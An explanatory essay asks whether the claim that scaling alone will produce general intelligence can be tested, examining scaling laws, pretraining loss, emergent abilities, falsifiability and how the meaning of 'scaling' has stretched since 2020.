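# Can the claim that scaling alone will reach general intelligence be assessed when its target keeps shifting?

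## What the scaling claim says and why it is hard to judge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with intellectual abilities about as broad as a human's. It has no agreed definition or test. The scaling claim holds that enlarging current AI systems, with bigger models, more data and more computing power, will produce AGI without any fundamentally new idea. A great deal of money depends on whether this is true. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the yearly AI infrastructure spending of large technology firms such as Microsoft and Google at more than $300 billion. They call whether scaling will suffice arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

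### How developers train a model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large formula that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage from the training data, checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. The computer repeats this with other passages, covering billions of tokens.

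The loss measures how bad the model's guesses are. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss for that guess is one bit. A probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Researchers average the loss over text that the model did not see in training.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate it at about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads 23 billion tokens once needs roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A machine that does a million billion operations a second would take about two and a half days to do them.

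Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text in bulk, is only the first stage. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a proof or a piece of software, a checker scores the attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. They can also use more compute when a finished model answers a question, by letting it write out long working or try several approaches first, without changing its parameters. Developers can scale up any of these three, so two people who both talk about "more compute" may mean different things.

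Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on one popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects rose from about 44 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86 percent for several models by 2024. A benchmark score is a different quantity from the loss, and both are at best proxies for general intelligence.

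### Where the claim came from

The usual starting point is *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, did well for a while, and then lost to simpler methods that used far more computation. He concluded that the methods that win in the long run are those that keep improving as computation grows, and he named two, search and learning. The essay never mentions AGI, and it doesn't imply that the methods of 2019, or of today, are enough. A new learning method that made better use of computation would fit the lesson just as well as a larger version of an old one.

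Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, then quantified the idea. They trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a smooth, predictable curve as parameters, data or compute grew, while the shape of the network (how deep, how wide) hardly mattered. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5 percent, but the curve showed no sign of flattening in the range they tested, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. They advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of GPT-3 to that advice.

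The step from loss to general intelligence is most explicit in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. He was reacting to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could pick up a new task from a few examples although nobody had trained it to do so. His "strong" scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, simply training ever larger networks will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. The "weak" version, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, is that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, each of which can then be scaled up. He argued for the strong version on the grounds that a model cannot predict text as well as a person does unless it can also reason about what the text describes. He admitted that this had always felt to him a bit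 like a magic trick. He had thought that the necessary data might not exist, or that the models might get stuck on surface patterns, but he changed his mind when GPT-3 kept improving where he had expected the gains to fade. He wrote that he did not know what a further fall in loss would bring, and that he knew of nobody who did.

Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, made the boldest statement of the claim on 14 May 2022, just after DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that could do hundreds of tasks, from captioning images to controlling a robot arm. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote on Twitter, in a thread that The Next Web (2022) printed in full. The slogan spread more widely than the rest of the thread, which explained that scale meant making models bigger, but also safer and more efficient, with "smarter memory" and "innovative data". De Freitas added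 that these problems needed research, and gave the example of S4, then a new design for handling long sequences. It is hard to tell which items on that list count as enlarging an old method and which count as inventing a new one.

### The critics, and what both sides have said since

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks, replied the same day. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022), he named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but conceded that the name was not entirely fair because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. Marcus objected that the systems of the day still made errors no person would make (an image generator could not put a red cube on top of a blue one), that errors of this type had survived decades of growth, and that success on some problems does not guarantee success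 on all. Later that year he restated the claim more clearly, as AGI from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation", and listed ways it could fail: too little data in the world, too little compute, or some important ability that does not improve with size. His candidate for such an ability was understanding indirect answers. For example, a person who is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and answers "I wore gloves" means no. The best model in one study got 80.6 percent of such cases right, and for most models size made almost no difference. Marcus thought a permanent ceiling like that on even one important task might refute the claim.

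Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a more technical case in "AI scaling myths" (2024), on their blog AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that the scaling curves describe only how well a model predicts the next word, whereas users care about new abilities, and no known law governs when those appear. They also argued that developers were close to the limit of good training data. By their estimate, all the speech on YouTube would yield less text than one current model had already been trained on. They concluded that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Much of that claim depends on what counts as scaling "alone". Narayanan and Kapoor picture progress as a ladder on which each new general technique is a rung, with an unknown number of rungs to come. If larger models with a newly invented memory reached AGI, they could call the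 memory another rung, de Freitas could call it a solved "scaling challenge", and both sides could claim to have been right.

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* (2025), 76 percent rated success "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The headline mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches. If anything, this makes the result stronger evidence against language models, since anyone who doubts that all current methods together will suffice must also doubt that one of them will. Fortune (2025) reported the figure alongside the view of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that "just scaling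 up LLMs" (large language models) will not produce human-level AI.

The 76 percent figure is weaker evidence about the world than it looks. The survey had 475 participants, two thirds of them academics, and they chose which themes to answer. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the AGI figure may also rest on far fewer than 475 people. The reported wording gives no date, and the field had no agreed definition of AGI. An earlier poll of language-processing researchers, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), deliberately left AGI undefined, and 57 percent still agreed that recent work had brought it significantly closer. When respondents may have different definitions in mind, their answers cannot simply be added up.

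The argument is still not settled. Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the hypothesis "holds up". In his 2020 essay, he had also asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards models a hundred times larger, trained on video and robot data as well as text and built into agents that learn and plan. The answer in a note dated October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." Sarma and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, a co-author of the scaling-law paper who now runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. They also cite a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different doubt, about how fast even very capable AI would change the economy.

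Marcus moved in the other direction. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, said that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI, and treated compute at answering time as a new thing to scale. After the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December, Marcus, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, counted Sutton among those with serious concerns about the current approach. Sutton was not retracting anything, since his 2019 essay had promised so little. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of AGI, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but no proof of AGI. The model did extremely well on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, a sort of test on which Narayanan and Kapoor had found language models weak two years before. It did so partly by writing itself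 compact symbolic descriptions of each environment. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic models for nearly a decade, found this "extraordinarily vindicating", but it also fits de Freitas's 2022 forecast that big networks would have no trouble creating and manipulating symbols.

### Recipe, target, deadline, judge

Disputes like this one can go on indefinitely because the claim, as people usually put it, leaves four things open.

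In the scaling claim, the recipe is everything about how a system is built and trained apart from its size. Unless the claim's supporters say beforehand which changes to the recipe are allowed, they can count any later invention as part of scaling, and critics can count any small improvement as a departure from it. The target is what the system must do. Marcus took AGI to mean AI at least as good, as resourceful and as wide-ranging as human intelligence, while Sarma and colleagues require only that it do most economically valuable work. Forecasts can differ by decades even between targets that sound alike. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

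The claim also needs a deadline or a limit on compute. Without one, its defenders can answer every disappointment by saying that the models are not yet big enough. Marcus's observation that scaling "has failed" by 2025 counts against a forecast for 2025 but is only weak evidence against one for 2040. Finally, somebody has to judge the results, and a company with a product to sell will read them differently from a critic with a reputation to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor accused chief executives of diluting the meaning of AGI to save face.

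A fixed version of the claim states its target, recipe, deadline and judge. Few versions state all four. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a 70 percent probability that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" would reach AGI by 2040. This forecast has a deadline and a very permissive recipe, and his post indicates a target, the automation of most cognitive labour, but he does not name a judge.

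Once the terms are fixed, a claim is confirmed if there is strong evidence for it that would have been unlikely had it been false. It is falsified if something happens that the claim, as stated beforehand, ruled out. It is undetermined if it is clear enough to be true or false but the evidence has not settled which. It is dissolved if it has no answer as worded, because people who agree on all the specific facts still differ over the words. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes roughly this last view of the whole question, which he calls "probably ill-conceived" because he thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless.

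Suppose someone claims that scaling, combined with research on memory, will produce a system able to do all office work by 2040, as judged by an independent panel after blind trials. In 2035 a company presents a model trained with a thousand times the compute of its predecessors. It does any office job as well as a competent employee but cannot repair a boiler, and it relies on a new kind of memory invented in 2031. The panel passes the model, so the claim is confirmed. If the claim had been about scaling alone, it would be undetermined, because nobody knows whether the larger model would have managed without the new memory. If the target had included repairing boilers, the claim would also be undetermined, with five years left to run. If the deadline had been 2030, the claim would already have been falsified. If the company had been the judge, it might have declared success in 2032 with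 a weaker model that the panel would have rejected. If nobody had specified the method, target, deadline or judge, people could agree on all the facts about the model and still disagree about whether scaling had produced AGI.

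## What falling prediction error can and cannot show

Researchers can test the scaling claim most precisely where it concerns loss. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) split the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, loss falls as a power law of training compute. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. (Gwern had used the same terms to distinguish whether new algorithms are needed.) They argue that an experiment could easily refute the weak version, but that it holds little interest on its own, because people care about loss only if they expect abilities to come with it. The strong version matters a great deal, but they think no experiment could refute it in its current form.

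### The power law

A power law for loss has the form L = aC^(−k), where L is the loss, C is the compute, a sets the starting level and k, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Multiplying the compute by ten always multiplies the loss by 10^(−k). Kaplan and his colleagues found in 2020 that k was roughly 0.05 for compute, according to the online notes *scaling laws*. With that exponent, a model with a loss of 3 bits per token would get down to 2.67 bits with ten times the compute, a cut of about 11 percent, and to 2.12 bits with a thousand times, a cut of about 29 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

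The scaling law would fail if a developer used ten times the compute and the loss hardly moved, and many sceptics have expected such a flattening. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak version also gives a range for the exponent, 0.1 to 0.35. Read strictly, that range is already wrong for language models, because the exponents in the 2020 paper for compute, data and model size are all below 0.1. This error rather helps their argument, because only a claim with numbers can be shown false so clearly.

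Later fits usually add a constant, so that L = E + aC^(−k). The constant E is the irreducible loss, which no predictor could remove because text is not fully predictable. If a sentence reports the toss of a fair coin, even a perfect model can only give heads and tails a probability of one half each, and it loses one bit either way. Suppose 1.5 of the 3 bits in the example are irreducible. Ten times the compute then removes 11 percent of the other 1.5 bits, so the total falls by only about 5 percent. When a loss curve flattens, the method may have stopped working, or there may be little left to predict. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows E for ordinary text.

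Extra constants also make the law harder to refute. "Broken" scaling laws, which join several power laws with bends between them, can fit curves that a single power law cannot. A commenter on *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws* objected that such a formula cannot predict where the next bend will come. The reply was that it can if the bend is gradual enough and there are a very large number of training runs, but not if the bend is sharp.

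The most striking recent figures do not test the law, because they show loss by date rather than by training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which outsiders would need to check whether the points lie on a power law.

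### From better prediction to ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the term "compression hypothesis" for the usual explanation of why a machine that is good at guessing the next token should be good at anything else. A model cannot memorise all its training text, and memorised text would not help with new text, so it has to find regularities that summarise the text compactly. According to the hypothesis, the most compact summary of some data is a model of the process that produced it. A model with a lower loss should therefore contain a better simulation of the world, and abilities should follow from the simulation.

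Addition is a simple case. There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, and the training text contains only a few of them. A model that memorises those few will predict the rest badly, while one that learns to add will get them all right and need less room to do it. Gwern made this argument about GPT-3, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar one in 2023. Pachocki, who takes much the same view, thinks most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

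The weak step is the one from "compact" to "simulation of the world". The theorems behind it concern a technical kind of simplicity, roughly how many different patterns a family of models can fit. They don't guarantee that the simplest good predictor will resemble the physical process behind the data, so researchers have to look inside models to see whether it does. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a model that learned the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board that affected its moves. Other researchers found language models that represent colours in a way that allows a sort of arithmetic on them. This is decent evidence that prediction sometimes produces a model of the thing predicted. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and nobody has shown that language models do the same for subjects without exact rules, such as office politics.

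Loss can also be compared with what models can do. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), on the news site overfeed.news, lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI uses natural logarithms instead of bits, so a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent. A remarkably modest improvement in prediction separates the first ChatGPT from a system that solves open problems. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks performance in practice.

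Pretraining loss and benchmark performance go together best when little else changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that two models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss tend to do equally well on benchmarks. But it matters which text is used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

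Later training can break the link between prediction error and capability. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, answered Pachocki in December 2026. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, its developers had also used the compression argument to explain their work.

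In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The pattern also appears outside OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that the ability of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed pretraining loss rises about half as fast as ability at the frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

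Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. If he is right, a falling loss supports the scaling claim, but a flat loss is only weak evidence against it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the two models are clearly not equally able. Whether the gains from reinforcement learning count as scaling is a separate dispute about the recipe.

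### Sudden abilities and harsh tests

In the early 2020s, language models seemed to gain abilities without warning. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their examples included following logical arguments, understanding sport and interpreting figures of speech. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this definition far too broad, since nearly everything a child learns would count as emergent. They prefer two conditions from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues: performance must jump sharply from almost nothing to nearly full marks, and it must be hard to predict when this will happen.

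In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues doubted that many abilities met these conditions and argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance p of getting each token right. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the model's expected score is p^10, which is about 0.001 when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.8, 0.35 when p is 0.9, and 0.90 when p is 0.99. A model whose p rises steadily can therefore seem to learn almost nothing until p reaches 0.8, and then seem to acquire an ability such as arithmetic suddenly.

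To check this, they rescored the GPT models' answers to arithmetic problems by counting how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong. With this measure, the sudden jump became a steady climb. They also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

The jumps still matter, because a shopkeeper needs the whole bill to be right and one wrong digit makes it wrong. The critique also doesn't explain every jump. Lourie and colleagues mention some that persisted when researchers changed the metric. But it does weaken the idea that nobody could predict the jumps. If p rises smoothly, a researcher can measure it in small models, extend the curve and estimate when whole answers will start to come out right.

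The argument that the strong version is unfalsifiable depends heavily on this. A hypothesis that some unnamed ability will appear at some unknown size rules nothing out. If a larger model gains an ability, the hypothesis has succeeded, and if it gains none, the next model might. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore asked supporters to name the abilities in advance and to register their predictions before training. (They also doubt that tests designed for humans measure the same thing in machines, which would be a problem even for a correct prediction.)

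### How well can researchers predict abilities?

OpenAI had already extrapolated GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Their own study, done at Apple, is a more thorough test. They used the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where C is compute, Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. As compute grows, A/C^α shrinks towards zero, so Q approaches one. If α were 0.2, a model that got half the questions right would get about 65 percent right with ten times the compute.

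Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average. The error was about half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are good results on a test the formula could easily have failed. In a direct comparison, the formula missed by 1.5 points, while methods that first predicted loss from compute and then score from loss missed by more than 4, because errors in the first step grew in the second. This counts slightly against the view that loss is the natural link between compute and ability.

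Other groups have had similar success. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to extend the score curves of other models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard formula. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports fits that stayed accurate on new models over a thousandfold range of training compute.

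Lourie and colleagues, however, called such laws unreliable. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably with scale. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could make a large difference. One test of common sense showed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments but an irregular one in another's, which used fewer answer choices, among other differences. The exact figure of 39 percent deserves some caution, since someone had to decide which curves looked predictable, and *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* questions how far reasonable observers would agree.

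Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group left out. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They also kept the training recipe the same. When they trained models on plain web text instead of a mixture with code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance. So researchers can predict fairly well how an ability will grow once it has begun to show, if the recipe is fixed and the increase in compute is modest. They are much worse at predicting when an ability that no model yet has will appear, which is what the strong version is about.

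Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, came closer to this harder problem. They gave 91 small tasks to models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters at many points during training, and noted when each model first passed a fixed score on each task. The models passed the tasks in much the same order, even when trained on different data, with an average correlation of 0.81 between models. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Tasks that combined two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", usually came after both skills, but in 22 of 76 cases they came before at least one.

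The researchers could also predict how a model's score on a combined task would rise during training without using its scores on that task. But the prediction relied on a pattern of activity extracted from the model while it was doing the task correctly. The method therefore requires a model that already has the ability, and cannot forecast what an untrained model will learn to do. The stable order in which abilities appear is more promising. If it held for larger models and harder tasks, someone could test a prediction that one named ability will appear before another.

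Little of this kind exists at the frontier. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not name them, and *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that he thinks nobody yet has the tests to assess them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. Pachocki's forecast improves on this by giving a figure for the loss, but because it doesn't specify the abilities, any impressive new one in that range would seem to confirm it.

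So Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right about the strong version as they define it, partly because their definition requires the new abilities to be unpredictable. An ability that somebody predicts correctly therefore no longer counts as an example. Without that requirement, the strong version becomes a set of ordinary claims, each about one ability, one recipe and one amount of compute. Many of these claims are falsifiable, and some have been tested and passed, though none of those that passed concerns general intelligence.

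### A claim with no upper limit

Even if everyone agreed on what AGI is and how to test for it, the claim that some amount of scaling will reach it could still be impossible to refute, because it doesn't specify how much compute is needed. If a model trained with 10²⁷ operations fails the test, the amount needed may be 10²⁸, or 10³⁵.

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, discussed statements of this form in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). "There are white ravens" is a purely existential statement because it places no limit on where or when the ravens might be. One white raven proves it, but no observation can contradict it, because nobody can search the whole universe, past and future. Conversely, one white raven refutes "there are no white ravens", but no number of black ones proves it. Popper thought that purely existential statements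 were not, on their own, part of empirical science, though he did not think they were meaningless or even false.

By this standard the critics take the greater risk. A single successful model would refute their claim that no amount of scaling will reach AGI. Those who hold that some amount will reach it can respond to any failure by waiting for a larger model. Under the power law L = aC^(−k), the loss never stops falling, so there is always a better predictor to wait for. The irreducible term could in principle allow a test. If a model reached the lowest possible loss and still fell short of AGI, that would be strong evidence against the idea that good enough prediction brings general intelligence, at least for that kind of text. But nobody can tell whether a model has reached the lowest possible loss until someone knows what that loss is.

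The practical remedy is to limit the search. The blog post *Falsificationism is false* uses the example of life on Mars. Anyone who searched the whole planet and found nothing would have refuted the claim that there is life there, because Mars is finite. A compute limit makes the scaling claim testable in the same way. A developer could, at great expense, refute the claim that "with this recipe, a model trained with at most 10²⁹ operations will meet this target." One failed run at the limit might not be enough, since the engineers could have made a mistake, and since Lourie and colleagues found tasks on which larger models do worse. A few careful runs at the limit, together with the smaller ones developers will have tried along the way, would make it hard to blame the failure on such problems.

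A deadline guarantees an answer, but the answer depends partly on funding. "Scaling will produce AGI by 2035" is false if 2035 ends without AGI, even if the reason is that investors stopped funding larger models and nobody built them. In that case, the claim about what 10²⁹ operations can do would remain untested. A compute limit is therefore better for someone who mainly wants to know whether scaling works, though the answer may never come.

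## What counts as scaling alone

A compute limit fixes how far developers may scale but doesn't specify what they may scale, and the meaning of "scaling" has shifted along with the target. In 2020 it generally meant adding parameters, training text and compute, whose effects Kaplan and his colleagues had measured. Six years later people also use the word for long runs of reinforcement learning, for letting a model work for hours on one question, and sometimes for giving it a better memory.

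### How the word stretched

At first, scaling mostly meant making models larger. GPT-3 was mostly a larger version of GPT-2. Critics agreed that this was scaling but denied that more of it would be enough to reach general intelligence.

More data was also part of the claim from the start. Training on more text of the same sort is plainly scaling, but developers have also changed the sort of text they use, which makes size harder to separate from method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, describe how public training sets changed. The 2019 set held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the compilers were scraping the whole internet and training a separate program to pick out the pages that make models better. A supporter in 2020 would probably have accepted this filtering as routine data cleaning,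 though a critic could fairly have answered that the filter was a new invention.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger departure, since the scaling laws of 2020 covered only pretraining. The critic has the better case here, because Gwern's strong hypothesis was that simply training larger networks would be enough, and a second training method is hard to fit under "simply". A supporter could reply that this had always been the idea, since Gwern was already anticipating agents that learn and plan in 2020. Once developers had the method, they could scale it too. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the compute that went into reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining compute by the time of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The commenter thought the resulting burst of progress might be a one-time effect.

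Supporters' accounts of scaling differ on whether it includes using more compute at answering time. Sutton named search, along with learning, as a method that keeps improving with computation, and a model that tries several approaches before it answers is doing a kind of search. Gwern's account is about larger networks, so it does not cover this case, where the network stays the same size however long it works. By 2025 Marcus, a critic, was willing to call answering-time compute a new thing to scale.

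Tools, memory and teams of agents came last. The software that gives a model these things is called a harness. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a harness for programmers in which the model keeps notes when it runs out of room for its working text and can search its earlier work. Several copies of a model can also share a job, with one dividing up the work. Going from ten copies to a thousand is scaling in an obvious sense. But people designed the note-keeping system, and a critic who had complained in 2020 that language models had no memory would have seen it as proof that the complaint was right.

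One can reasonably argue that all of this still counts as scaling. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. Pachocki similarly thinks the later methods mostly make use of intelligence that was already there. If they are right, the new steps only bring out abilities the model already had because of its size. That is a causal claim, however, and it needs its own evidence.

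### What "alone" claims

Suppose a small model trained with an old recipe misses the target, and a large model trained with a new recipe meets it. The extra compute might have been enough by itself, the new recipe might have been enough by itself, or the developer might have needed both. To find out whether scaling alone was enough, the developer would have to train the large model with the old recipe. Developers almost never do this, because few companies will spend heavily on training a model with methods they know are out of date.

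To test the claim, researchers would first write down the whole recipe: the architecture, where the data comes from and how they select it, the stages of training, how much of the compute each stage gets, and the harness. Some settings have to change with size, such as how far each training step moves the parameters, so the researchers would also fix the rule for changing these before they start. They would then train a series of models, each with perhaps ten times the compute of the last, otherwise keep the recipe the same, and test every model against the target.

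The amount of data has to grow too, even though the way of selecting it stays the same. At six operations per parameter per token, a model that read the 9 billion tokens of the 2019 dataset once would need nearly two million billion parameters to use 10²⁶ operations, about ten thousand times as many as GPT-3 had.

Researchers have run small versions of this experiment. The scaling-law studies measured loss, and Krajewski and colleagues measured benchmark scores. Patel and Han also varied the recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published model design, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. They trained combinations of these at several levels of compute and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At their largest budget, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and the same switch in design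 had the same effect as using 3.7 times. The two gains hardly depended on each other. Adding the effect of the data to the effect of the design accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

So better recipes did something that size had not done at that budget, which was only 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times less than 10²⁶. Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design matters little. They think the main contribution of model design was to make large training runs possible. As networks grow, the numbers used to adjust them during training can become extremely large or shrink to almost nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to be practical. Much of the research on model design went into removing these obstacles. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text.

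This is a problem for the frozen-recipe experiment. Training the 2019 design with 10²⁶ operations might well break down before it produced a model worth testing, and engineers would have to repair the run. A supporter of the scaling claim would call the repairs maintenance, while a critic would say the old recipe had failed and been replaced. The experiment is better suited to future runs, with a current recipe that already works at large scale and a written list of the repairs engineers may make.

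For the largest models there are only accidental comparisons. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretrained model, yet it scored lower than o3, which owed much of its gain to reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists nearly equal losses for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, though their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and that headlines had already declared scaling dead some months earlier. People were disappointed by scaling in the 2020 sense, while companies were putting more and more compute into the other kinds of scaling.

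Such comparisons are hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that more compute at answering time, heavier reinforcement learning and long written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Progress sped up at about that time on three of the group's four measures. The exception was a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If that explains the exception, part of the acceleration depended on what developers chose to train for, and a larger budget alone would not have produced it.

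A later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, reports that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The blogger attributes each company's single speedup to its adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic began a year or so after OpenAI. The timing is fair evidence that the change of method mattered, because general growth in the industry's compute would probably have lifted both companies at the same time. But it doesn't separate the effect of the new method from that of the compute used for it, since each company presumably began to use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning when it sped up.

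### How much came from compute

The usual way to compare compute with ideas is to estimate how much compute a better training recipe saves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can match a given model with a sixth of the compute after one year and a thirty-sixth after two.

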